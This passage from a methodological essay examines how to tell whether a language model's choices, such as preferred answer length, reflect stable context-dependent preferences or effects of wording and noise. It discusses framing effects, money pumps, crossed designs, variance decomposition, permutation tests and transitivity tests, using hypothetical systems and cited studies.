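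Dietrich and List reply that every scientific theory depends on auxiliary assumptions like this one. When Mercury strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier and others defended the theory by proposing an extra planet, Vulcan. The idea was reasonable, but the planet didn't exist, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's. A list of properties should likewise be judged by its predictions. We can use System A's short list to predict what it will do with a fifth wording, but we can't do this with System B's long list.

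On this approach, the researcher decides whether two prompts pose the same choice by considering what could plausibly matter to the chooser's psychology. This rules out many differences between prompts for people, but far fewer for language models, because Mazeika and colleagues and Foster found that the letter A and an option's position can drive a model's answers. System C may in fact choose as it does because it likes the letter A. Even if that explains its choices, it doesn't justify them. C's preference about length is still unstable in the sense defined earlier, because the letter gives no reason to want a different length.

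We also can't tell from choices alone which of several properties was the reason for them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines somebody who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, in a café that serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. This person would make the same choices there if they cared only about the colour of the cup. Code reviews also combine several features, such as indented text, technical vocabulary and a reader who programs, so a researcher has to vary these features separately to tell which of them matters to System A.

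### Options and frames

Economists take a simpler approach and split each choice into two parts. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write A for the set of options and f for the frame. A frame is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples of frames include the order of names on a ballot, the option an online shop preselects, and a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue.

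One of their models describes a chooser who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. Reversing the list may reverse the choice, although the chooser's opinion of every option stays the same. This could explain some of the order effects in language models. If a system chooses this way and finds both short and long replies acceptable, it will pick short when asked "Short or long?" and long when asked "Long or short?", and neither answer will show which length it prefers.

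Salant and Rubinstein warn against calling everything a frame. A matchmaker will choose different husbands for different women, but the woman is not a frame, because matching the same man to a different woman is a different outcome. Likewise, the task in System A's choices is part of the outcome, not a frame. But Salant and Rubinstein give no method for recognising such cases, and assume that we can already tell what a rational assessment would take into account.

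In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) separate the options in a choice from its other features, which they call the ancillary condition. They acknowledge that virtually any feature of a choice could be treated as a characteristic of the options. But then each option would be available in only one situation, and choices would not help show what is good for the chooser, which is what Bernheim and Rangel want to learn.

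One test is to imagine that somebody else makes the choice on the chooser's behalf. If a planner has to give you a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever decides, so it is a feature of the car. When you would have chosen, and how a salesman would have put the question, no longer apply once the planner decides, so these conditions are called ancillary.

The test works well for answer length. Suppose the user lets a different program decide how long System A's next answer should be. The answer will still be a code review, so the task belongs to the options. The word order of the question to System A would no longer be part of the situation, and neither would any essay that System A happens to be working on when the user asks about tomorrow's review, so these don't belong to the options.

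It works less well for Sen's guest. If the host hands out the fruit, the guest can eat the last apple without being rude. The rudeness depends on the guest making the choice, so it counts as an ancillary condition. That is acceptable for Bernheim and Rangel's purpose, since a host who wants to please the guest probably should hand over the apple. But an ancillary condition can still be a good reason, and here the rudeness was an excellent reason to decline. Bernheim and Rangel say that different analysts may draw the line between ancillary conditions and the rest of the choice in different places, and that their method works wherever it is drawn.

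Once there is a line, Bernheim and Rangel accept only the verdicts that survive every ancillary condition. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the chooser never picks the other when the first is available. At temperature zero, with wording as the ancillary condition, System A unambiguously chooses short code reviews and long answers to everything else. Systems B and C have no unambiguous choice in any of the four tasks. But if the researcher treats the task as ancillary too, A's verdicts vanish as well. (*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* disputes the whole arrangement, and argues that frames matter to welfare even though the person doesn't control them when choosing.)

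### A trader who can only change the words

Another test of whether a reversal matters is whether a trader could make money from it. Philosophers call this a money pump. Suppose System C has a ticket to write a short review of a program, and it can swap this for a ticket to write a long review of the same program, or swap back, for one cent per swap. The trader can reword the offer for free but can't change anything else.

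1. C has the short ticket. The trader asks, "Short or long?" C picks long, pays a cent and gets the long ticket.
2. The trader now asks, "A: short, B: long". C picks A, pays a cent and gets the short ticket back.

C is back where it started and has two cents less, and the trader can begin again. At the choice rates in its table, C accepts each offer with probability 0.9, so a hundred offers cost it about 90 cents. (This assumes that one cent is too little to affect its answers, and that it doesn't notice what is going on. A model that starts every conversation afresh has no way to notice.)

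System A does much better but still loses some money. It chooses a short code review at a rate of 0.9 under every wording, so it sometimes gives up the short ticket by chance and then pays to get it back. In the long run, it has the short ticket nine tenths of the time and gives it up with probability 0.1, and it has the long ticket one tenth of the time and gives it up with probability 0.9. That makes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 swaps per offer, or 18 cents per hundred offers. This loss comes from random sampling, so at temperature zero A would never pay, while C would still pay every time.

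The trader could not exploit A by talking about essays instead, because a ticket for a code review and a ticket for essay feedback are different goods. At temperature zero, A might pay once to get a short review and once to get a long essay comment, and after that the trader has nothing left to sell it.

Suppose instead that a single switch sets the length of everything A writes. A would pay a cent for "short" before each code review and a cent for "long" before each essay, for as long as the work continued. A gets an answer of the right length for every cent, though this case looks more like a money pump. A commuter who buys a ticket to work every morning and a ticket home every evening also ends each day back home with less money, but that doesn't make the commuter's preferences contradictory.

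The trader can exploit one kind of context-dependent system, whose desires about future work change with its current task. If A wants short reviews only while it is reviewing code, it might pay while writing an essay to make tomorrow's review long, then pay during another review to make it short again. If the trader can switch A's task as easily as the wording of the prompt, A can keep paying without ever writing tomorrow's review.

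The trader's restriction to rewording matters because a trader who could change the facts could charge almost anybody. If a trader could make it rain, for example, people would pay for umbrellas, but they would not be inconsistent, because the weather would have changed.

A defender of System C can still say that it lost nothing, because it values having the option with the letter A and paid for that. The money pump doesn't refute this, but it makes the claim easier to check by adding money to Dreier's question to Maurice. If C values the letter for its own sake, it should be willing to pay to have its questions lettered, and it should prefer a long review that it chose as "A" to an identical one that it chose as "B". If it doesn't care how it got the ticket, the defence fails.

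Sellers profit from framing in economic models. *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) studies a seller who uses framing to influence buyers, who can reverse the purchase after the effect wears off. Framing that is not too strong lowers total welfare in regulated markets where all buyers are alike, but raises it in markets with different kinds of buyers if only a few of them have a low willingness to pay.

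### When the wording is evidence

All of this assumes that rewording a choice changes only the words, and psychologists have tended to assume the same. The survey article *Framing Effects* gives the usual definition, that a framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a decision lead to systematically different choices. It notes that people commonly take such effects as evidence of incoherence.

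Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions don't necessarily pose the same choice. They also have to be information equivalent, which means that the listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat", although both labels describe the same beef. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that somebody who calls beef "75% lean" may be implying that beef is typically less lean than that, and a sensible shopper can take this into account.

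Two rival explanations treat the shopper as biased. "Lean" may have pleasant associations, or, according to query theory, the label may make people look for the beef's good points first and therefore find more of them. Leong and colleagues (2017) contrast both with the information account, because associations and the order of one's thoughts have nothing to do with how good the beef is. An experiment that finds only a shift between the two labels is compatible with all three explanations.

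The same worry applies to the most famous framing experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman (1981). A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the programmes are described by deaths, most people prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 will die. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, points out that the frames are sometimes wrongly assumed to be equivalent, in which case we can't conclude anything about framing effects. For instance, somebody might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200".

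The list of options can also be informative. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs suggest that the restaurant has a skilled cook, who would probably prepare a steak well.

A small calculation shows how a system with fixed values can change its answer with the wording. Take the system from the previous section that valued a short code review 4 points above a long one, and long essay feedback 4 points above short feedback. Suppose a user writes "How long should the feedback be?" without mentioning what the feedback is on. As before, a vague option is worth the probability-weighted average of the ways it could come true. If the probability that it is a code review is p, the advantage of a short answer is

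4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4

which is positive when p is more than one half. Now suppose that code and essays are equally common, and that 60 percent of programmers but only 20 percent of students write in clipped lowercase, while the rest write formally. For a clipped message, p = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and a short answer is better by 2 points. For a formal message, p = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third, and a long answer is better by about 1.3 points. The system should switch from short to long when the same question arrives in a formal register.

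If the message stated that the feedback was on code, p would be 1 in both registers, and the formal tone would no longer be a reason to write more. So a researcher can check whether a system is using the wording as evidence by stating the fact the wording suggests. If the shift disappears, the system was probably using the wording as evidence of that fact. If it remains, the system either infers something else from the tone or responds to the tone itself.

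In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the chooser has nothing to learn from the frame. His example is Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice his daughter to Artemis so that his fleet could sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez takes this to refute the extensionality principle, which says that preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described. He is less forgiving of ordinary laboratory effects, and considers people irrational if they learn that two labels on a packet of meat are equivalent and still don't adjust.

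*Ceteris paribus preferences* (2022) replies that we can keep the principle if we include frames among the things we choose between. This is another redescription, and it has the same drawback as before unless somebody limits which frames can be included. The paper also suggests that Agamemnon's preferences hold only when other things are equal. He prefers obeying a goddess and detests murder, each considered in itself, but he hasn't worked out what to do when the same act is both.

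Some unstable preferences in AI systems seem to come from two stable concerns that the model has no settled way of weighing. Suppose a model has to decide whether to tell a beginner that their novel is bad. It might say yes when the question is about honesty and no when it is about discouraging a new writer. Both considerations apply whichever one the question mentions, so the wording gives the model no new reason to choose differently. Its preference is unstable, but for a more interesting reason than a bias toward whichever option is labeled A.

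### A working criterion

For experiments on language models, a usable rule seems to be that two prompts pose the same choice if they match on every feature that could give a reason to choose differently, both in what they state and in what their wording makes likely. The researcher lists these features before seeing the answers and says whose reasons count. If a system chooses differently on two prompts that match on the list, this is evidence of instability. Anyone who wants to explain the difference by adding another feature has to use that feature to predict answers to untried prompts.

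Whether two prompts pose the same choice depends on whose reasons we use, because the chooser, the user and the developer may disagree about which differences matter. Suppose a model writes more careful answers to people who say "please". It might be fair to say that the model cares about courtesy, and a Humean would not object. A developer who wants every user to get the same quality of help would treat courtesy as irrelevant and count the shift as instability. Neither the Humean nor the developer is making a factual mistake about the model.

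It is often hard to tell whether two prompts pose the same choice when they name the options differently. "Short or long?" and "concise or thorough?" may look like paraphrases, but "concise", unlike "short", implies that nothing important is left out. A system that picks "long" and then "concise" may have switched because the second prompt offered a better option. The safest remedy is to define the options by a feature that both wordings share, such as a limit of 100 words.

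Changing a prompt's language often changes more than its wording. A question in Portuguese makes it more likely that the user lives in Brazil or Portugal, which is a good reason to recommend different trains or a different tax form, but not to value one stranger's life over another's. Etiquette is an intermediate case. When the system decides how formal a letter of complaint should be, it may be following the customs of the people who speak the language. If the prompt states where the user lives, its language provides less additional information, but still some, because a Brazilian who writes in English may want an English sort of letter.

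Changing the role a prompt assigns to a model can also change the choice. For example, Chawla and colleagues' instructions for judging jokes include the role of a professional comedian. If the role only makes the model sound more confident, it is a rewording. But if it amounts to a request for a professional's opinion instead of an ordinary listener's, the two prompts pose different choices, and a model that answers them differently may be following its instructions.

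The order of the options is usually just a matter of wording, but it can carry information. People who ask "Tea or coffee?" may be more likely to have tea ready. Even if a researcher shuffles the order at random, the model doesn't know that, so it could be making a reasonable guess about the person asking when it favors the first option. Telling the model that the order is random removes this reason for favoring the first option.

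A prompt can even suggest that there is no real user. People write instructions like "Reply with only the letter" in tests, so a system that keeps code reviews short to save a programmer's time might conclude that no programmer is waiting. If it then picks the long answer, the wording has changed its beliefs about the situation, and the test has not measured what it prefers when somebody will read the review.

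## How can repeated measurement separate context effects from noise?

After listing the features that could give a system a reason to choose differently, a researcher needs to find out which differences between prompts affect its choices. The answers can vary because of context effects, wording effects, interactions and sampling noise, which the researcher can separate by collecting answers in the right pattern.

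### Repeating identical prompts

Suppose a fourth system, D, picks the short answer with probability 0.3 on every prompt. If the researcher runs each of the sixteen prompts once, D gives about five short answers in no clear pattern. So does System B, because its four rates of 0.9 and twelve rates of 0.1 add up to 4.8. The researcher therefore can't distinguish a system with a definite leaning on every prompt from a system with none by running each prompt once. A hundred runs per prompt would be enough, because D's observed rates will all be close to 0.3 and B's will be close to 0.9 or 0.1.

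The noise floor is the variation between batches of identical runs. If the true choice rate is p and the researcher runs the prompt R times, the variance of the observed rate is p(1 − p)/R. For a true rate of 0.9 or 0.1 and 100 runs, that is 0.09/100 = 0.0009, or a standard deviation of three percentage points. Two batches of the same prompt will typically differ by about four points, so a five-point gap between two wordings is within the range expected from noise, while an 80-point gap is far outside it.

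If a model is openly available and answers in one token, researchers can read its choice probabilities directly instead of repeating the question. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles labelled 1 and 2 and recorded the probability each model assigned to each number.

The researcher has to measure the noise floor at the same settings as everything else. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models grade dialogue, answers and summaries, using five versions of each grading instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With one fixed instruction, five identical runs agreed at 0.89 when the temperature was close to zero, but at only 0.39 when it was 0.7. When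 the instruction varied, again at a temperature close to zero, average agreement lay between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what the models were grading. These values are well below 0.89, but comparing them with the floor of 0.39 would have shown little or no wording effect in most of the tasks.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares rewording with resampling on questions that have right answers. At a temperature of 0.7, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of running one wording five times, made it more likely that at least one attempt would succeed and less likely that all of them would. Rewording therefore had an effect beyond sampling noise, but that noise can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language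 Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of variance to sampling the same model again, and warns that researchers who run each prompt once may mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt.

Sampling at temperature zero makes a near toss-up look like a strong preference, and it also exaggerates the effect of wording. If a model picks an option at a rate of 0.45 under one wording and 0.55 under another, temperature zero turns those rates into 0 and 1, and the variance between wordings rises from 0.0025 to 0.25.

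If a model refuses to answer a question in all ten runs and the researcher records its scatter as zero, the model will look perfectly stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids this by marking the scatter as undefined when fewer than two runs produce a valid answer.

### Several wordings, and the options in both orders

The next step is to write several wordings of the same choice. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires the wordings to share the same task, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise the researcher is averaging answers to different questions.

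The researcher should also swap the order of the options. The two lettered wordings in the tables do this only partly because they always list A first, so a preference for the letter A produces the same answers as a preference for the first option. To separate these preferences, the researcher needs four lettered prompts, one for each combination of which letter comes first and which letter stands for the short answer.

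According to *GYROval*, Zheng and colleagues found that models react more to the letters than to the positions, and that telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias. I think the second finding counts against the charitable explanation that models treat the order as a hint about what the speaker has in mind.

*GYROval* also shows how easily a benchmark can get this wrong. It measures cultural values by how often a model picks the option that stands for one pole of a value. An automatic check could tell which option this was in 141 of its 225 scenarios, and in 129 of those it was the second option. The main run kept the order fixed. A model that simply leaned towards second options would have scored as more secular or more emancipated than it was. (A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the records omit its size and which models took part.)

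### Crossing contexts with wordings

Suppose a researcher writes four wordings but uses only one for each context. Code reviews get "A: short, B: long", essays get "Short or long?", travel advice gets "Long or short?" and casual chat gets "A: long, B: short". System A's choice rates are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. System C's rates are the same, because the wording it favours happened to be used for code reviews. The researcher can't tell from these rates whether a system prefers short code reviews or the option labelled A.

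The remedy is a crossed design, in which every context appears with every wording. That is why the tables for A, B and C have sixteen cells instead of four. Many evaluations, including *Brittlebench (2026)*, use a nested design, in which each test question has its own set of rewordings. A nested design can show that rewording matters, but not whether a given rewording would have the same effect on another question. *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of the prompt's share of the variance as an upper bound, because that share also includes chance differences between runs.

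Crossing doesn't help if each context has only one description. If every code review prompt says "Review this Python function", a shift towards short answers may be due to code reviews, Python or the verb "review", and no number of runs or question wordings will show which.

The researcher has to describe each context in several ways. For code review, one prompt may contain a function and a request to find bugs, another a message from a colleague who wants comments on a change, and a third a note that the program checks code before release. Suppose the choice rate is 0.9 for each of these descriptions and 0.1 for each of three descriptions of essay feedback. That looks like a context effect. If the code review rates are instead 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, their average is still higher than the essay average, but only because of one description. A researcher who used only the first description of each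 context would see 0.9 against 0.1 in both cases.

These descriptions remain nested in their contexts, since a description of a code review can't describe an essay, but the researcher can cross every description with every wording of the question. Four contexts, three descriptions of each, four wordings and 100 runs make 4,800 calls. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used a crossed design on eight real models and ran every prompt once before running any prompt a second time. If the money had run out, the study would have lost whole rounds of repetition rather than scattered cells.

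### Splitting the variance

With a crossed design, we can write every observed choice rate as a sum:

choice rate = mean + context + wording + interaction + scatter

The mean is the average rate over all cells. The context term is how far a context's average lies above or below that mean, and the wording term is the same for a wording. The interaction is whatever is left of the cell's true rate, and the scatter is the difference between the true rate and the observed one. (With several descriptions per context, there is another term for the description.)

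Systems A, B and C all have a mean rate of 0.3. System A's rate of 0.9 for code reviews is this mean plus a context term of 0.6, and its rate of 0.1 for the other tasks is the mean plus a context term of −0.2. System C has terms of the same size, but they are for wording instead of context. For System B, every row and column averages 0.3, so the context and wording terms are all zero and the interaction accounts for all the variation in its rates.

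To get the variance, we square each cell's distance from the mean and average the results:

(4 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.2²)/16 = 0.12

In a balanced crossed design, the variances of the separate terms add up to this total:

| System | Context | Wording | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the researcher runs each prompt once, scatter adds about 0.09, nearly as much as everything else combined. It adds about 0.009 with ten runs per prompt and about 0.0009 with 100.

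The table describes these sixteen cells. Usually we want to know about wordings nobody has tried yet, so statisticians treat the wordings, and sometimes the contexts, as a sample and estimate the variance in the wider population. A's context component then becomes 0.16, because the estimate divides the sum of squares by three instead of four. B's interaction becomes 0.213, and its context component becomes −0.053. The estimate can be negative, although a true variance can't, because the method subtracts the variance we would expect among the row averages by chance from the variance observed. With an interaction as large as B's, we would expect the row averages to differ a little by chance, but their observed variance is zero. Hung sets negative estimates to zero and reports which ones they were, since they mean that the design couldn't separate the effect from noise.

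*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the interaction fraction, which compares how much the averages of prompt templates differ with how much the templates' results differ on a single example. System B would score 1 because its wordings have identical averages but give very different results within each context. System C would score 0.

Whether a context effect looks like an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a liking for the letter A adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing an option, log(p/(1 − p)). This moves a choice rate of 0.5 to 0.73, but a rate of 0.9 only to 0.96, because rates can't exceed 1. The letter's effect therefore varies on the scale of choice rates, which is an interaction, even though it is constant on the log-odds scale. Running the analysis on both scales helps show how much the choice of scale matters. When Messing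 did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the share of variance linked to the prompt rose from 2.7 to 6.1 percent, although differences between questions dominated on both scales.

### How well would the result carry over to new wordings?

The split can also tell us how much to trust a profile of context averages. In generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, the generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in a measured profile that a fresh sample would reproduce. For contexts, it is:

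G = V(context) / [V(context) + V(interaction)/W + V(scatter)/(W × R)]

W is the number of wordings, R is the number of runs of each prompt, and V(scatter) is the variance of a single run, which is 0.09 for our three systems. With four wordings and 100 runs, System A has a coefficient of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.000225), or 0.998. The coefficient is 0 for B and C because they have no context variance.

The formula omits wording variance because a wording that raises the rate by the same amount in every context doesn't affect the comparison between contexts, as long as the researcher uses the same wordings in all of them. To estimate the rate itself, for example to find out whether a system usually writes short code reviews, the researcher needs to add V(wording)/W to the denominator. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute reliability.

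Real systems will have some of everything. Suppose a system has a mean rate of 0.5, a context variance of 0.04, a wording variance of 0.01, an interaction variance of 0.04 and a scatter of 0.16 per run. The researcher can afford 100 calls per context and has to decide how to spend them:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.88 |
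| 20 | 5 | 0.92 |

With one wording, even a million runs can't raise the coefficient above 0.5, because extra runs reduce only the scatter. *GYROval* cites a real example from Žatuchin, in which the coefficient rose only from 0.347 to 0.365 when repeats increased from 1 to 20. Messing similarly found that asking each MMLU question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as dividing the budget according to the variance split. The better plan there was mostly to ask more questions, because the prompts made little difference. Messing suggests running a small pilot first to see where the variance comes from.

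Using 100 wordings with one run each would be a mistake, because the researcher could no longer separate the interaction from the scatter and would probably struggle to find 100 wordings that pose the same choice.

### Predicting answers the researcher has held back

The parts of a variance split always add up to the total, however arbitrary the pattern, so a better test is to hold out some of the data and predict it from the rest.

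A researcher can leave out one wording at a time and predict its choice rate in each context by averaging the rates for the other three wordings. For System A, every prediction is exact. For System B, the prediction for a cell with a rate of 0.9 is 0.1, because the other three cells in its row are all 0.1, and the squared error is 0.64. The prediction for a cell with a rate of 0.1 is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.367, for a squared error of about 0.071. With four cells at 0.9 and twelve at 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.213.

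If the researcher ignored the context and guessed 0.3 every time, the error would be only 0.12, which is lower than the error from predicting with B's answers to the other wordings.

System C has the same error as B in this test. To tell them apart, the researcher leaves out a context and predicts each cell from the same wording in the other three contexts:

| System | Error when predicting a new wording | Error when predicting a new context |
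|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.213 |
| B | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| C | 0.213 | 0 |

With real data, scatter adds a little to every error, so even A wouldn't reach zero.

Prediction also guards against mistaking a model's limits for noise in what it describes. If we left the context term out of our sum, System A's variance of 0.12 would go into the leftover term, and we might call A erratic. Economists can make this mistake with people. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) examines experiments in which people repeatedly divided money between two risky assets. Economists often fit a formula for a person's preferences to such choices and treat the remaining spread as imprecision.

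Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi separated two possible sources of this spread: choices that contradicted each other, and coherent choices that didn't fit the formula. Both predicted a larger spread, and poor fit did so even among people with no detected contradictions. When the researchers used three of the studies to predict the spread for people in the fourth, the two sources together explained about 82 percent of the variation, while contradictions alone explained 33 percent. So a person or an AI system can look noisy because the researcher has the wrong theory of what they want.

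### Could the pattern be luck?

A table with only four contexts and four wordings can show a pattern by chance. Researchers can check for this with a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from shuffled copies of the same numbers.

In System A's table, each column contains one 0.9 and three 0.1s. The researcher randomly shuffles the four rates across contexts within each column and recalculates the context variance. This preserves any wording effects but breaks the link between context and choice. There are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely arrangements of the four 0.9s, and in four of them all the 0.9s are in the same row. The probability of getting a context variance as large as A's by chance is therefore 4/256, or about 0.016. System B's context variance is zero, so every shuffle produces a variance at least as large. Shuffling doesn't change System C's table, because the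 rates within each column are identical.

The researcher has to shuffle whole cells, not individual runs. Suppose a system's 0.9s fall haphazardly, with two in the code review row, one each in the essay and travel rows, and none in casual chat. The row averages are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. With 400 runs behind each average, the difference between code review and casual chat is far too large to be run-to-run noise, so shuffling the runs would make the evidence for a context effect look overwhelming. But 232 of the 256 possible placements of the 0.9s give at least as much context variance. The difference is real for these four wordings, but there is no reason to expect it with four new ones.

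Counting repeated answers as independent observations is a mistake called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* has 225 scenarios, and most models answered each one 30 times at temperature zero, with nearly identical results. Treating these as 6,750 observations would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, so the researchers counted scenarios instead.

Like shuffling, simulation can show what chance alone would produce. Hung estimated the share of the differences between models' preferences that changes with the method of asking. Even if the method has no effect, an estimate from limited data is rarely exactly zero. Hung therefore generated 200 synthetic studies of the same size, in which each model had one fixed set of preferences and the method made no difference. The average share was 0.278, so an estimate of 0.3 from the real data would have been little evidence that the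 method matters.

Testing more preferences makes a false alarm more likely. If a researcher tests twenty preferences that don't depend on context and accepts any result with a probability below 0.05, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. System A's result of 0.016 would no longer pass. With six wordings instead of four, the same behaviour would have a probability of 4/4⁶, or about 0.001, and would pass.

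Holm's method is a bit less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest probability with the full Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with the threshold for one fewer test, and so on until a result fails. Subasic and colleagues used it with 10,000 shuffles per comparison. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, which suits a search through many preferences.

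Even without a correction, it helps to compare the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. Trhlik and colleagues re-ran their experiment on preferences between countries with Llama 3.3 70B at five lower temperatures. At most 3 of 30 comparisons with the original run reached the 0.05 level, where chance would produce one or two. In contrast, 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts reached that level. Changing the context clearly affected preferences more than changing the temperature did.

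### Variable choices from consistent preferences

A system that chooses differently on different runs of the same prompt isn't necessarily confused about what it wants. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of Jim, a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers the adviser a choice of two places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Jim thinks this is irrational because the preferences are circular.

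The adviser always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines the days. Her preference depends on a context that Jim forgot to record, and a crossed design with the day as a factor would have revealed it.

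Regenwetter and colleagues use this to distinguish variability, where someone doesn't want the same thing at all times, from structural inconsistency, where the preferences at a single moment contradict each other. They propose a mixture model, in which a person has a consistent ranking on every occasion but the ranking can change between occasions. This model rules some things out. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, then for any three options:

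P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Jim's adviser just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. The sum for this adviser is 1.1, which breaks the condition, even though its choices look much more reasonable. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce them. If the first two preferences are each reversed a tenth of the time, the third can be reversed at most a fifth of the time, but here it is reversed 30 percent of the time.

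Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets from earlier experiments, in which different people made the choices. Twelve broke the condition, but only four did so by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce in 107 tests. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, reached a similar conclusion with gambles from a classic experiment designed to make people contradict themselves. People's choices varied but fit a model in which each person moves between consistent rankings, with ties allowed. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that the choices of people with damage to part of the frontal lobe also fit a model of this kind.

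Counting circular preferences is no substitute for such a test, because a single reversed preference can create one circle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine somebody who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 over 2, there is one circle of three numbers. If it is preferring 0 over 101, there are a hundred such circles.

Birnbaum, in a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues, describes a rival to the mixture model that explains variable choices as occasional mistakes by people whose true preferences stay fixed throughout a block of trials. One way to compare the two models is to ask the same question twice within a block. Suppose somebody chooses each of two options half the time overall. Their two answers will agree half the time if they draw a new ranking for every answer, but 82 percent of the time if they keep one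 preference for the whole block and make mistakes on a tenth of their answers. For a language model, the closest thing to a block is probably a single conversation, so a design that starts a fresh conversation for each run can't distinguish the two models.

Chawla and colleagues' explanation for circular choices in language models is a mixture model of this sort, in which repeated runs draw on several consistent rankings. But this explanation doesn't fit every model. Song and colleagues tested for the same condition, along with some others, and found substantial and systematic violations of transitivity in many of their 20 models.

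A preference can also pass the test without being stable. A system could rank short, medium and long answers consistently on every prompt, and so fit the mixture model, even if its ranking changed with the order of the words.

### A repeatable pattern may not be a desire

System A passes every test in this section. All of its variance comes from context, its coefficient is close to 1, and we can predict its answers to new wordings. But a reliable measurement may not measure the right thing. It can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos.

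The programs A learned from may have come with short comments, so that the word "short" just tends to follow code. This would be a disposition to answer in a certain way, like the stutter in the encyclopedia's example, and it would produce the same table. Song and colleagues claim only to measure how consistent a model's output is, not to recover the process behind it.

It helps to look at what A does as well as what it picks. If A wants short code reviews, it should write them when nobody asks about length, and cut a long draft when it has the chance. If it answers "short" nine times out of ten and then writes three pages, the table shows how A answers questions about length but is weak evidence of the length it wants.

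## How can one tell that a shift follows the condition itself?

Even if System A writes short code reviews as reliably as it picks them, its behaviour has at least four possible explanations. It may have a conditional desire for brevity. It may react to a surface cue that usually comes with code reviews, such as indented text in a fixed-width font. It may believe that programmers expect short reviews, and go along with whatever the user expects. Or training may have given it a habit of writing little after code, as people sign their names without thinking about what the signature is for.

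All four explanations predict a choice rate of 0.9 for ordinary code reviews and 0.1 for ordinary essays, under every wording. To tell them apart, a researcher needs prompts for which the explanations predict different choices.

### Code reviews that don't look like code

One way to separate the condition from a cue is to present each without the other. For the condition without the cue, a user describes a program in ordinary sentences ("It goes through the list of customers, and whenever it finds a duplicate it deletes both") and asks what is wrong with it. For the cue without the condition, a student's essay arrives in a code block, indented and in a fixed-width font, with a request for feedback. The predicted choice rates for "short" are:

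| Prompt | Conditional desire | Surface cue | Belief about the user | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program described in sentences | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | in between |
| Essay in a code block | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | in between |

The prediction for a habit is vague because it depends on what the training examples had in common, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

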